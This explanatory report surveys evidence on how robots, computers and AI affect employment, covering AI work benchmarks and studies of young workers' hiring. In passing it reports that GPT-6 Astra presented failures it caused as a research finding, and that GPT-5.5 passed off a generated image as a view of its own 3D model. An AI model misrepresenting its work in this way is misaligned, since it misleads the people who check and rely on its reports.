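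| Other local jobs per extra robot | Fell | +2.0 |
| All local jobs per extra robot | About −6 | +0.3 |

The German total is uncertain. On the wider of the study's two margins of error, a robot could have eliminated as many as four jobs or created more than four. That range excludes the six jobs lost per robot in the American areas, so the two countries do seem to differ. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) notes that other research on Europe has not found the job losses seen in America either.

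Part of the difference is that each German robot displaced fewer factory workers. Dismissing people is expensive in Germany, and Dauth and colleagues find that the job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Factory workers in areas more exposed to robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, often after moving to better-paid and less routine work. Manufacturers cut back mainly by hiring fewer young people, who went into services instead or were more likely to go to university. Without mass layoffs, local businesses did not lose customers as businesses in the American areas did.

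Workers who had to leave their plant saw their earnings drop and not easily recover, while the earnings of those who stayed rose. Robots therefore widened the earnings gap between people who had started out in similar jobs.

Most of the new service jobs were in firms that sell to other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies. Some of these jobs may not have been new, because when a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, a factory job becomes a service job and total employment stays the same. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have sped up this kind of outsourcing.

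Exports probably helped too. The gains in services came mainly from robots in car manufacturing, and Germany sells cars all over the world. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* argues that countries with better systems for developing and spreading technology use robots to improve their trade balance, which lets them produce more at home. But countries can't all improve their trade balances at once. Similarly, firms in France and Spain that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense, according to research summarised in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). Germany's experience is therefore good evidence that institutions can protect workers, but weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone automated.

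The number of robots alone is a poor guide to how many people still work in factories. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a study of robot tasks, reports that South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, compared with 307 in the United States. Yet production workers make up about 10% of employment in South Korea and 5.5% in the United States, though the two countries define production workers differently. Countries with more industry have more use for robots, so this comparison can't show that robots create jobs.

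The American estimates are also based on a small increase in robots. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025 alone, almost three times as many as the United States added between 1993 and 2007.

### How computers thinned out the middle

Computers spread much further than robots and changed office work as well as factory work. A conventional program follows explicit rules, so it is best at tasks whose rules someone can write down, which economists call routine tasks. These include adding up accounts, filing records and repeating the same step on an assembly line, and they made up much of the work in many middle-wage jobs.

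Programmers could not write down the rules for running a department, designing a bridge, cleaning a hotel room or calming a toddler. Managers and engineers are well paid, while cleaners and childcare workers are not, so the work that remained was increasingly at the two ends of the pay scale, a pattern called job polarisation. The economist David Autor concludes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2016) that new technology mostly changed which jobs were available and what they paid, without reducing their number.

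Automation may have had a very large effect on pay. Planet Money (2021) reported that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute as much as 70% of the rise in American inequality since 1980 to machines taking over the work of people on middle and low incomes. The version they published in 2022 attributes 50% to 70% of the changes in pay between groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex, to automation. Groups that had done a lot of routine work in rapidly automating industries fell behind the others. The estimate does not measure how much automation contributed to the fortunes of the very rich, or to differences within a group, like those among German factory workers.

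Polarisation may not continue in the same form. A 2026 study rates occupations by their exposure to robotics, meaning how much of their work robots might affect. Average exposure is 0.23 standard deviations above the mean in the worst-paid group of occupations and 0.65 below it in the best-paid group. Future robots could therefore compete with the low-paid workers whose jobs computers did not replace. These ratings describe where robots might be useful, but they don't show that anyone has lost work.

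### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who think work will not run out often cite bank tellers. Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s and took over the teller's most obvious task, but the number of tellers did not collapse. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) adds that bank employees moved from handling cash to "relationship banking", advising customers and selling them credit cards, loans and investments.

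If cash machines reduced the tellers in a typical branch from 20 to 13, a bank with 100 branches would need 1,300 tellers instead of 2,000. To keep all 2,000, it would have to open 54 more branches. American banks did open more branches, partly because branches had become cheaper to run and partly because states were relaxing laws that had restricted where banks could operate.

Later, customers began to bank online and by phone. They had less reason to visit a branch, so banks closed branches and the number of tellers fell. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2023), a study of American job titles, lists tellers among the occupations that declined substantially relative to others between 1980 and 2018.

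Until 2000, it was reasonable to conclude that automation was safe for bank tellers, but the later years alone could support the conclusion that it destroys their jobs. Cash machines replaced one task and left tellers plenty to do at the branch, whereas online banking replaced many of the reasons for having a branch. The case is therefore equally good evidence that partial automation can preserve an occupation and that this protection may not last. It does not show what happened to the people who would otherwise have become tellers.

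### Has new work kept up?

Displaced workers who found other work may well have entered occupations that were once rare or unknown. Autor and his colleagues measured such work with an index that Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people describe on the census form. When a title missing from the index keeps appearing, managers add it if they judge it distinct and common enough. The researchers compared successive editions to find new titles, discarding those that only reworded old ones. "Airplane designer" appears in the 1950 edition, nearly half a century after the Wright brothers' first flight.

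By one estimate, roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940, including 74% of professionals and 46% of workers in production jobs. MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows* puts the share at about 85% in health services, which include many kinds of aides and assistants.

A new job title doesn't always mean a new kind of work, so this finding does not show that 60% of today's work has appeared since 1940. The Census Bureau added "sommelier" to its index in 2010, but waiters had long recommended wine. The Bureau also doesn't record how many people hold each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as holding them, even if nearly everyone has an old title.

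Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, avoid that assumption by using the job descriptions that people wrote. On this measure, 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. The later starting date explains some of the gap between 18% and 60%, so we can't treat the lower figure as a correction of the higher one.

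New work pays more than existing work does for similar people, probably because few others have the skills yet. This advantage goes disproportionately to the young and the educated, and it fades as more people learn the skills. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since 1980, new work for graduates has mostly been in the professions, while people without degrees have found it mainly in low-paid health and personal services. A displaced machinist could therefore find that few of the many new jobs paid what he used to earn.

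*New Frontiers* compares the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations to find out whether new work has kept pace with automation. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the tasks workers do. For example, a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine resembles the work of mail handlers. A patent counts as augmentation if it resembles what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails gave nail technicians something new to sell. Some patents count as both. Autor and colleagues then estimate how a 10% increase in each kind of patent affects an occupation's employment over a decade.

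| 10% more exposure to | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | −0.28% | −0.51% |
| Augmentation | +0.52% | +0.28% |

In one study, automation seems to have become more harmful to employment and augmentation less helpful. But the margin of error on the earlier automation estimate is so wide that the true effect could have been zero, or larger than the later estimate. A simpler method in the same study shows a clearer worsening. Autor and colleagues, who conducted the study, stress that their measures are too new to settle the matter.

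The study can't establish MIT News's claim that technology has replaced more American jobs than it has created, particularly since 1980. It compares occupations with each other, so it can show that automated ones declined relative to others, but not whether total job losses exceeded gains. The number of Americans with jobs grew by more than half between 1980 and 2018, partly because the population grew.

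Some separate evidence suggests that displacement has outpaced reinstatement. Workers' share of income in American business fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020, which is consistent with the task model. Dominant companies keeping more of the income could also have reduced it. Since 1980, new work has probably not fully offset automation's effect on workers' share of income, though it has helped to keep most people employed.

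### What became of the 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. "High risk" meant a more than 70% chance that automation would become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning experts first judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. An algorithm then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, using traits such as the dexterity, originality and persuasion each required.

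News reports often turned Frey and Osborne's estimate into a forecast that robots would take nearly half of all jobs, but it didn't cover how many employers would buy the machines or what displaced workers would do next. Acemoglu and Restrepo object in *Robots and Jobs* that such estimates can't show the overall effect of automation because they leave out how other industries and occupations respond. For example, machines took over most American farm work in the last century without causing mass unemployment.

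The estimate also treated everyone in an occupation alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn examined the tasks that individual workers reported doing. Many people in occupations rated high-risk also dealt with customers or solved problems, and the estimated share of jobs at high risk fell to 9% across 21 rich countries. The large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust both as forecasts.

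Nearly 20 million more Americans had jobs in October 2026 than in 2013. This disproves the headlines about job losses, but not Frey and Osborne's claim about what would become technically possible, which has until 2033 on its longer timescale. Their choice of safe occupations may turn out to be the weaker part of their work, because they treated originality and social skill as protection against computers years before language models could write poems or give advice.

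## How much of today's work AI can do

Frey and Osborne had to rely on experts' judgements about which occupations computers could take over. Researchers can now give AI and professionals the same assignments and compare the results. On a test of freelance work in November 2026, the best model completed about two in five projects well enough for a client to accept them, up from one in 40 a year earlier. But the main tests cover only work done on a computer, and none covers a whole job.

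### Office tasks

OpenAI's test GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (2025) explains that OpenAI chose well-paid office occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and that workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's, both unlabelled, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

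Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* reported that in the first GDPval results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of a sample of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 38.8%. Both companies have since released several generations of better models, so those scores are only a starting point. A later version, GDPval-AA, ranks models against each other and doesn't measure how often they match a person. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 still ranked above Anthropic's newer and more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

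The original scores may also have overstated AI's ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat formatting swayed the graders, because Opus 4.1 did well on spreadsheets and PDFs but lagged far behind people on plain text.

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built a harder test, the Remote Labor Index, from 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though the median was 11.5 hours and $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

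| Date | Best model | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest score, which comes from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The score is based on 240 projects, so chance could move it by about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain a doubling since October.

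The earlier part of the rise came from changes to the test setup as well as better models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving Fable 5 up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. That budget had also risen, from $30 to $150 a project. These changes matter little to an employer, who can buy the same tools, but they mean the models themselves probably improved less than the scores did.

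The 41.3% is also not the share of remote work AI can do, because the projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and the designers left out anything that required physical work, direct contact with the client, or a long wait to see whether it had succeeded.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's estimates for 26 models and shows that time horizons grew exponentially up to April 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to measure the best models.

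Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an employee. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point. It would then finish 90% of tasks that take a person 73 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take seven minutes. Models that find and correct their own mistakes can do better, but a long time horizon still doesn't mean anyone can leave a model alone for that long.

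The time horizon also doesn't carry over from software to other work. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A manager therefore can't use the time a task takes a person to decide whether to hand it over to AI.

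In November 2026 METR ran a pilot to measure how much a better model speeds up the people who use it (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but it shows how much a person's output can change when an employer upgrades the software.

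In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI mostly improved steadily on many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If that continues, people who work mainly with text should see AI get better at their job before it can do all of it.

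### From finished tasks to whole jobs

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, which included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would still have been sent back for revision or rejected, because meeting most of the requirements does not make a report usable. Epoch later repeated the test with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee.

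These results are compatible with the 41.3% on freelance projects. A freelance project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas an employee has to know what colleagues want and which unwritten conventions to follow. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graph. Brand and Burnham (2026) had warned in February, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs.

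This gap in context has narrowed. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model from OpenAI that asks questions when the answer could change the result, and that can keep searchable notes during long coding sessions instead of repeatedly summarizing everything. Meta's Muse Wonder led in October with 79.7% on a Scale Labs test of whether models notice missing information and ask about it. An assistant that fails to do this about a fifth of the time is useful, but someone has to know when it should have asked.

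Models have also become better at operating ordinary software, which much office work requires. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. They may also be harder to catch. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was studying, which someone reading only the write-up could easily have believed.

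Someone therefore has to check the work and answer for it, and AI is not yet a good enough checker. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the freelance projects accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a true view of its crude 3D model. A reviewer had to open the model in the right program to notice this, and AI still did that sort of task badly. Better computer use should help close this gap, but it would not settle who pays when a building plan turns out to be wrong.

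Dealing with people is the hardest part to judge, because most tests leave it out. AI can clearly handle some difficult conversations. The best model scored 88.4 on a Scale Labs test of how well models support someone in a crisis. But replying well to a distressed person is only part of a nurse's or social worker's job, and the score doesn't measure how many people would rather talk to a human. Mollick also points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks.

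### When AI is worth paying for

A model that can do a task may still cost too much. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. With a 41.3% chance of success, this saves money if the attempt, including the time spent checking it, costs less than 41.3% of the freelancer's fee. That is $261 for the average project in the Remote Labor Index and $83 for the median one. If AI is equally likely to succeed at both, an attempt that used the full $150 allowed for Fable 5 would be worth making on the average project but not on the median one.

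The cost also depends on how the customer runs the model. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task on a coding test at its "high" setting and $44.70 at its maximum, where it scored worse than at the setting just below. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that many tasks can't justify the price of the best model. But this obstacle is shrinking quickly. Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20% in November, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

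### Robots and driverless cars

Language models have begun to control robots. Hinchcliffe reports that on RoboDojo, which simulates a robot with two arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic showed Fable 5.2 using real robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and says the model improved at robotics tasks it had never trained on. If a general model can learn physical work this way, engineers may not need to build a new system for every job.

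Hinchcliffe rightly warns that doing well in a simulation is a long way from having a fleet of humanoid robots. A simulated arm can't wear out, drop a patient or block a corridor. An employer would need to know how many hours a robot can work between faults and what each hour costs, and neither the simulation nor a demonstration with a bottle cap shows that. Announcements about humanoid robots go well beyond the evidence. Musk talks of billions of them, but even he expected public sales to begin only around the end of 2027. Ordinary industrial robots already do a great deal of physical work, mostly in factories that engineers have arranged around them.

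Driverless cars are the most advanced case of AI doing physical work in public. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. On city streets where Waymo operates, AI can therefore do the main part of a taxi driver's job more safely than people.

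On 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets.

At half a million rides a week, a mistake that happens once in 100,000 rides happens five times a week. Human drivers make strange mistakes too, but a regulator can suspend one driver and leave the others on the road. Waymo's cars share the same software, so a fault in one may be in all of them. A company that replaced its whole workforce with copies of one model would face the same problem, even if the model made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

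### How widely people use AI

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI, which produces text, images and code, spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, reaching close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. Stewart adds that near-daily use has more than doubled. These figures measure people's habits and may count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, so they are weak evidence of how much work businesses have handed over to AI.

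Epoch AI is a small example of a business handing work over to AI. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Its staff still do the surrounding work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that freelancers' clients want AI used in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Those clients are still paying people, but the result for AI-related projects can't show what happened to freelancers in general.

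### The forecasts so far

Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human is already reasonably accurate in some fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and GPT-6 Astra helped to prove a result about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Yet the newest models still don't meet the standard of an ordinary employee at Epoch. "Smarter than any human" treats intelligence as a single quantity, but AI's abilities are too uneven for a single quantity to show which jobs it can do.

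Suleyman's forecast for office tasks, which runs to August 2027, is easier to check. It had not come true by December 2026. In October the best scores on Scale Labs tests of professional reasoning were about 62% in law and 60% in finance, and people still had to correct much of what AI produced. But the share of freelance projects that AI could complete nearly doubled between October and November, and one more doubling would take it above 80%. His forecast may therefore still come true for self-contained tasks, but the remaining eight months look too short for work that depends on context and judgement.

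These office tests provide little evidence about Musk's prediction that work will be optional by 2035 to 2045. For work to become optional, machines would also have to lift patients, rewire old houses and unblock drains at a price people could afford.

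## What AI has done to employment so far

National statistics don't yet show AI putting large numbers of people out of work. The clearest sign of an effect is that American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, because hiring has been slow in general.

### The American totals

U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment was lower than a year before.

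| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Labour force | 171.6 million | About 170.5 million |
| Employment rate | About 59.6% | 59.3% |

*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) gives the unemployment figures, and the earlier labour force figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). Together they imply that the number of people with jobs did not rise, so unemployment fell only because the labour force shrank by about a million. The fall in the labour force is itself uncertain, because it is slightly smaller than the 1.08 million or so that a 12-month change had to reach in November 2025 to be statistically significant. The Bureau also updates its population estimates every January, so part of the fall may be a correction.

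An ageing population can lower the employment rate without making it harder for anyone to find work. Suppose 65 of every 100 adults are under retirement age and 80% of them work, while 20% of the other 35 do. The employment rate is 59%. If one person moves to the older group and the share working in each group stays the same, the rate drops to 58.4%. The actual rate fell by about 0.3 points over the past year, half the drop in this example, so ageing could account for much of the fall.

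Lower immigration also slows the growth of the labour force, so the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Such slow job growth would have raised unemployment if the population were growing fast, but now it may not.

High interest rates make it expensive for employers to borrow and expand. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) mentions high rates and inflation as reasons for slower hiring. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so higher rates and AI, both possible causes of slow hiring, have overlapped for most of the period since then.

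Hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November, the slowest growth since May 2021, while prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less with an hour's pay. Rainey quotes one economist who calls the jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants work already has it. But if employers were struggling to find workers, we would expect pay growth to speed up. Weak demand for workers is probably part of the explanation, though we can't tell from the pay figures whether AI has weakened it.

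AI investment has also created jobs. Rainey credits it with helping manufacturing, which added 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026. Professional and business services, which include much office work that AI can partly do, added 269,000 in the year to October.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

To look past the general slowdown, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares people of the same age in different occupations. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, or how many of their tasks language models could do. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while home health aides have little exposure.

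Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues see no evidence of job loss across the economy.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

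A gap of 19% could arise even if no young workers lost their jobs. Suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, which is a gap of 18%, but everyone still has a job. In the ADP records, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew, by up to 11%. So young people did fall behind, but by much less than 19%.

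The age group also held only about 7% of the jobs in the sample in 2022, and more than half of those were in the exposed occupations. Even if every missing job were a net loss, the total would be less than 1% of employment, so the gap barely affects the overall figures.

Most of the change comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. German manufacturers had adjusted to robots in much the same way.

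The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used Anthropic's records of whether people ask its Claude models to do a task or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users often have Claude do the task. Their employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, and the effect faded with age. Occupations where people mostly work alongside Claude had no similar decline. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is partly responsible for the decline, because there is no obvious reason why high interest rates would produce it.

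Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have, than knowledge from practice. If they are right, employers are creating a problem for themselves, because people need a first job to gain practical knowledge.

Base pay has changed little, both for young workers and in occupations exposed to AI. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software and finance.

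### How much of the gap AI explains

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested other explanations. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after accounting for each factor.

| Factor they accounted for | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18% |
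| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9% |
| All three | −8%, with a margin of error that includes zero |

Interest rates therefore explain very little of the gap, at least on the measure used, which comes from the years before 2020. The result is also about the same without technology firms or computer occupations, so the end of the technology industry's hiring boom doesn't fully explain it.

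Education is harder to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills, employers might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimate would be closer to the truth. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, then accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the data which is right, so a reasonable range for AI's share of the gap is from less than half to nearly all of it.

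The timing also fits poorly with AI as the only cause. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed ones, by about 13 points by mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, mostly before ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took it well below its level in 2018 and 2019, and it kept falling after interest rates had peaked. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and his colleagues work, says that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

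As late as October 2025, AI could complete hardly any of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it had probably not replaced many whole jobs by then. But it could have reduced hiring by helping experienced staff do some of the work they used to give to juniors.

ADP's customers aren't typical of the country either, because they tend to be larger firms with more exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the ADP data but only 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the true gap could easily have been zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23% in the ADP data and 21% in the survey. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Some young people may also have gone to smaller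 employers that aren't in ADP's records. So we shouldn't apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

Government employment records do point in the same direction. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares combinations of industry and state, such as software firms in one state. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Here too, some of the decline may have begun earlier. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in Britain, but they date the start to 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year.

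Even taken at face value, the decline is slower than the one Amodei warned of, in which half of entry-level office jobs could disappear by 2030. If young people's employment in exposed jobs keeps falling at its average pace since 2022, it will be about 22% below its 2022 level by May 2030. Reaching half would require a much faster decline, which is possible given how quickly AI is improving.

### Two studies of new graduates

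In September 2026 two studies of recent graduates seemed to contradict each other. The first was *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026). They linked graduation records to employment and earnings records, so they could follow graduates into any job, including ones unrelated to their degree. They estimated each college major's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates used to enter, then compared the most exposed tenth of majors with less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT's release.

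Graduates of the most exposed majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have any job soon after graduating, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Earnings fell partly because fewer of these graduates worked in well-paid industries, such as information and professional services, and more worked in shops, hotels and restaurants. The differences shrank as people got further from graduation and changed jobs more often, but some remained when the data ended.

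Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, considers this some of the strongest evidence so far, but notes that earnings in the most exposed majors were already weakening before ChatGPT. The comparison also starts in 2022. If that was an unusually good year to graduate in a subject like computer science, some of the later decline was a return to normal.

The second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. It looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 who were no longer studying, and focused on June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that if AI had begun to keep graduates from finding work, the effect might first become clearly visible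 in the summer of 2026.

They found no significant rise in graduate unemployment compared with the previous four summers, with older graduates, or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who they compared | What they measured | Result |
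|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Number of workers | 19% gap |
| Tucker | Young workers in more and less exposed industries | Number of workers | 12% fall in the most exposed |
| Orr and colleagues | Graduates of more and less exposed majors | Employment and earnings | Down 5 points and 13% at first |
| Fairlie and Wu | All recent graduates with earlier ones and other groups | Unemployment | No significant rise |

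Studies differ in how they count a computer science graduate who would once have become a programmer but now works in a café. She is missing from the exposed occupations in the ADP data, and her low pay reduces the average in the Census Bureau study. In Fairlie and Wu's survey she has a job, so she does not add to unemployment. If she goes back to university instead, Fairlie and Wu exclude her, while Orr and his colleagues count her as having no job unless she works while studying.

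Comparing broad groups can also hide a decline in a narrow one. Suppose the most exposed majors produced a tenth of all graduates and only those graduates were affected. A 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by half a point, which a household survey could easily miss.

Fairlie and Wu's base years also include the first three summers after ChatGPT. If employers had already cut back on graduates in 2023 and 2024, conditions in 2026 could be just as bad without showing a jump. Orr and his colleagues describe the damage as fairly immediate, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu's results are good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect on them.

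The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years, and was higher in 2017. The Institute concludes that AI does not seem to be the cause of the weak job market.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI whether they used AI chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their 2025 paper found no significant effect on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Asking workers whether they use AI is better than guessing from their job titles. But the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own, and a study of people who have jobs may miss people whom employers never hired.

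The Budget Lab at Yale University has tracked how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States is changing. In 2025 its researchers found that the mix had shifted only a little faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread, and that the shift had begun before the release. This is good evidence against a large disruption by that date. The finding doesn't conflict with the ADP results, because a shortfall of young workers equal to less than 1% of employment would hardly change the mix.

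### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

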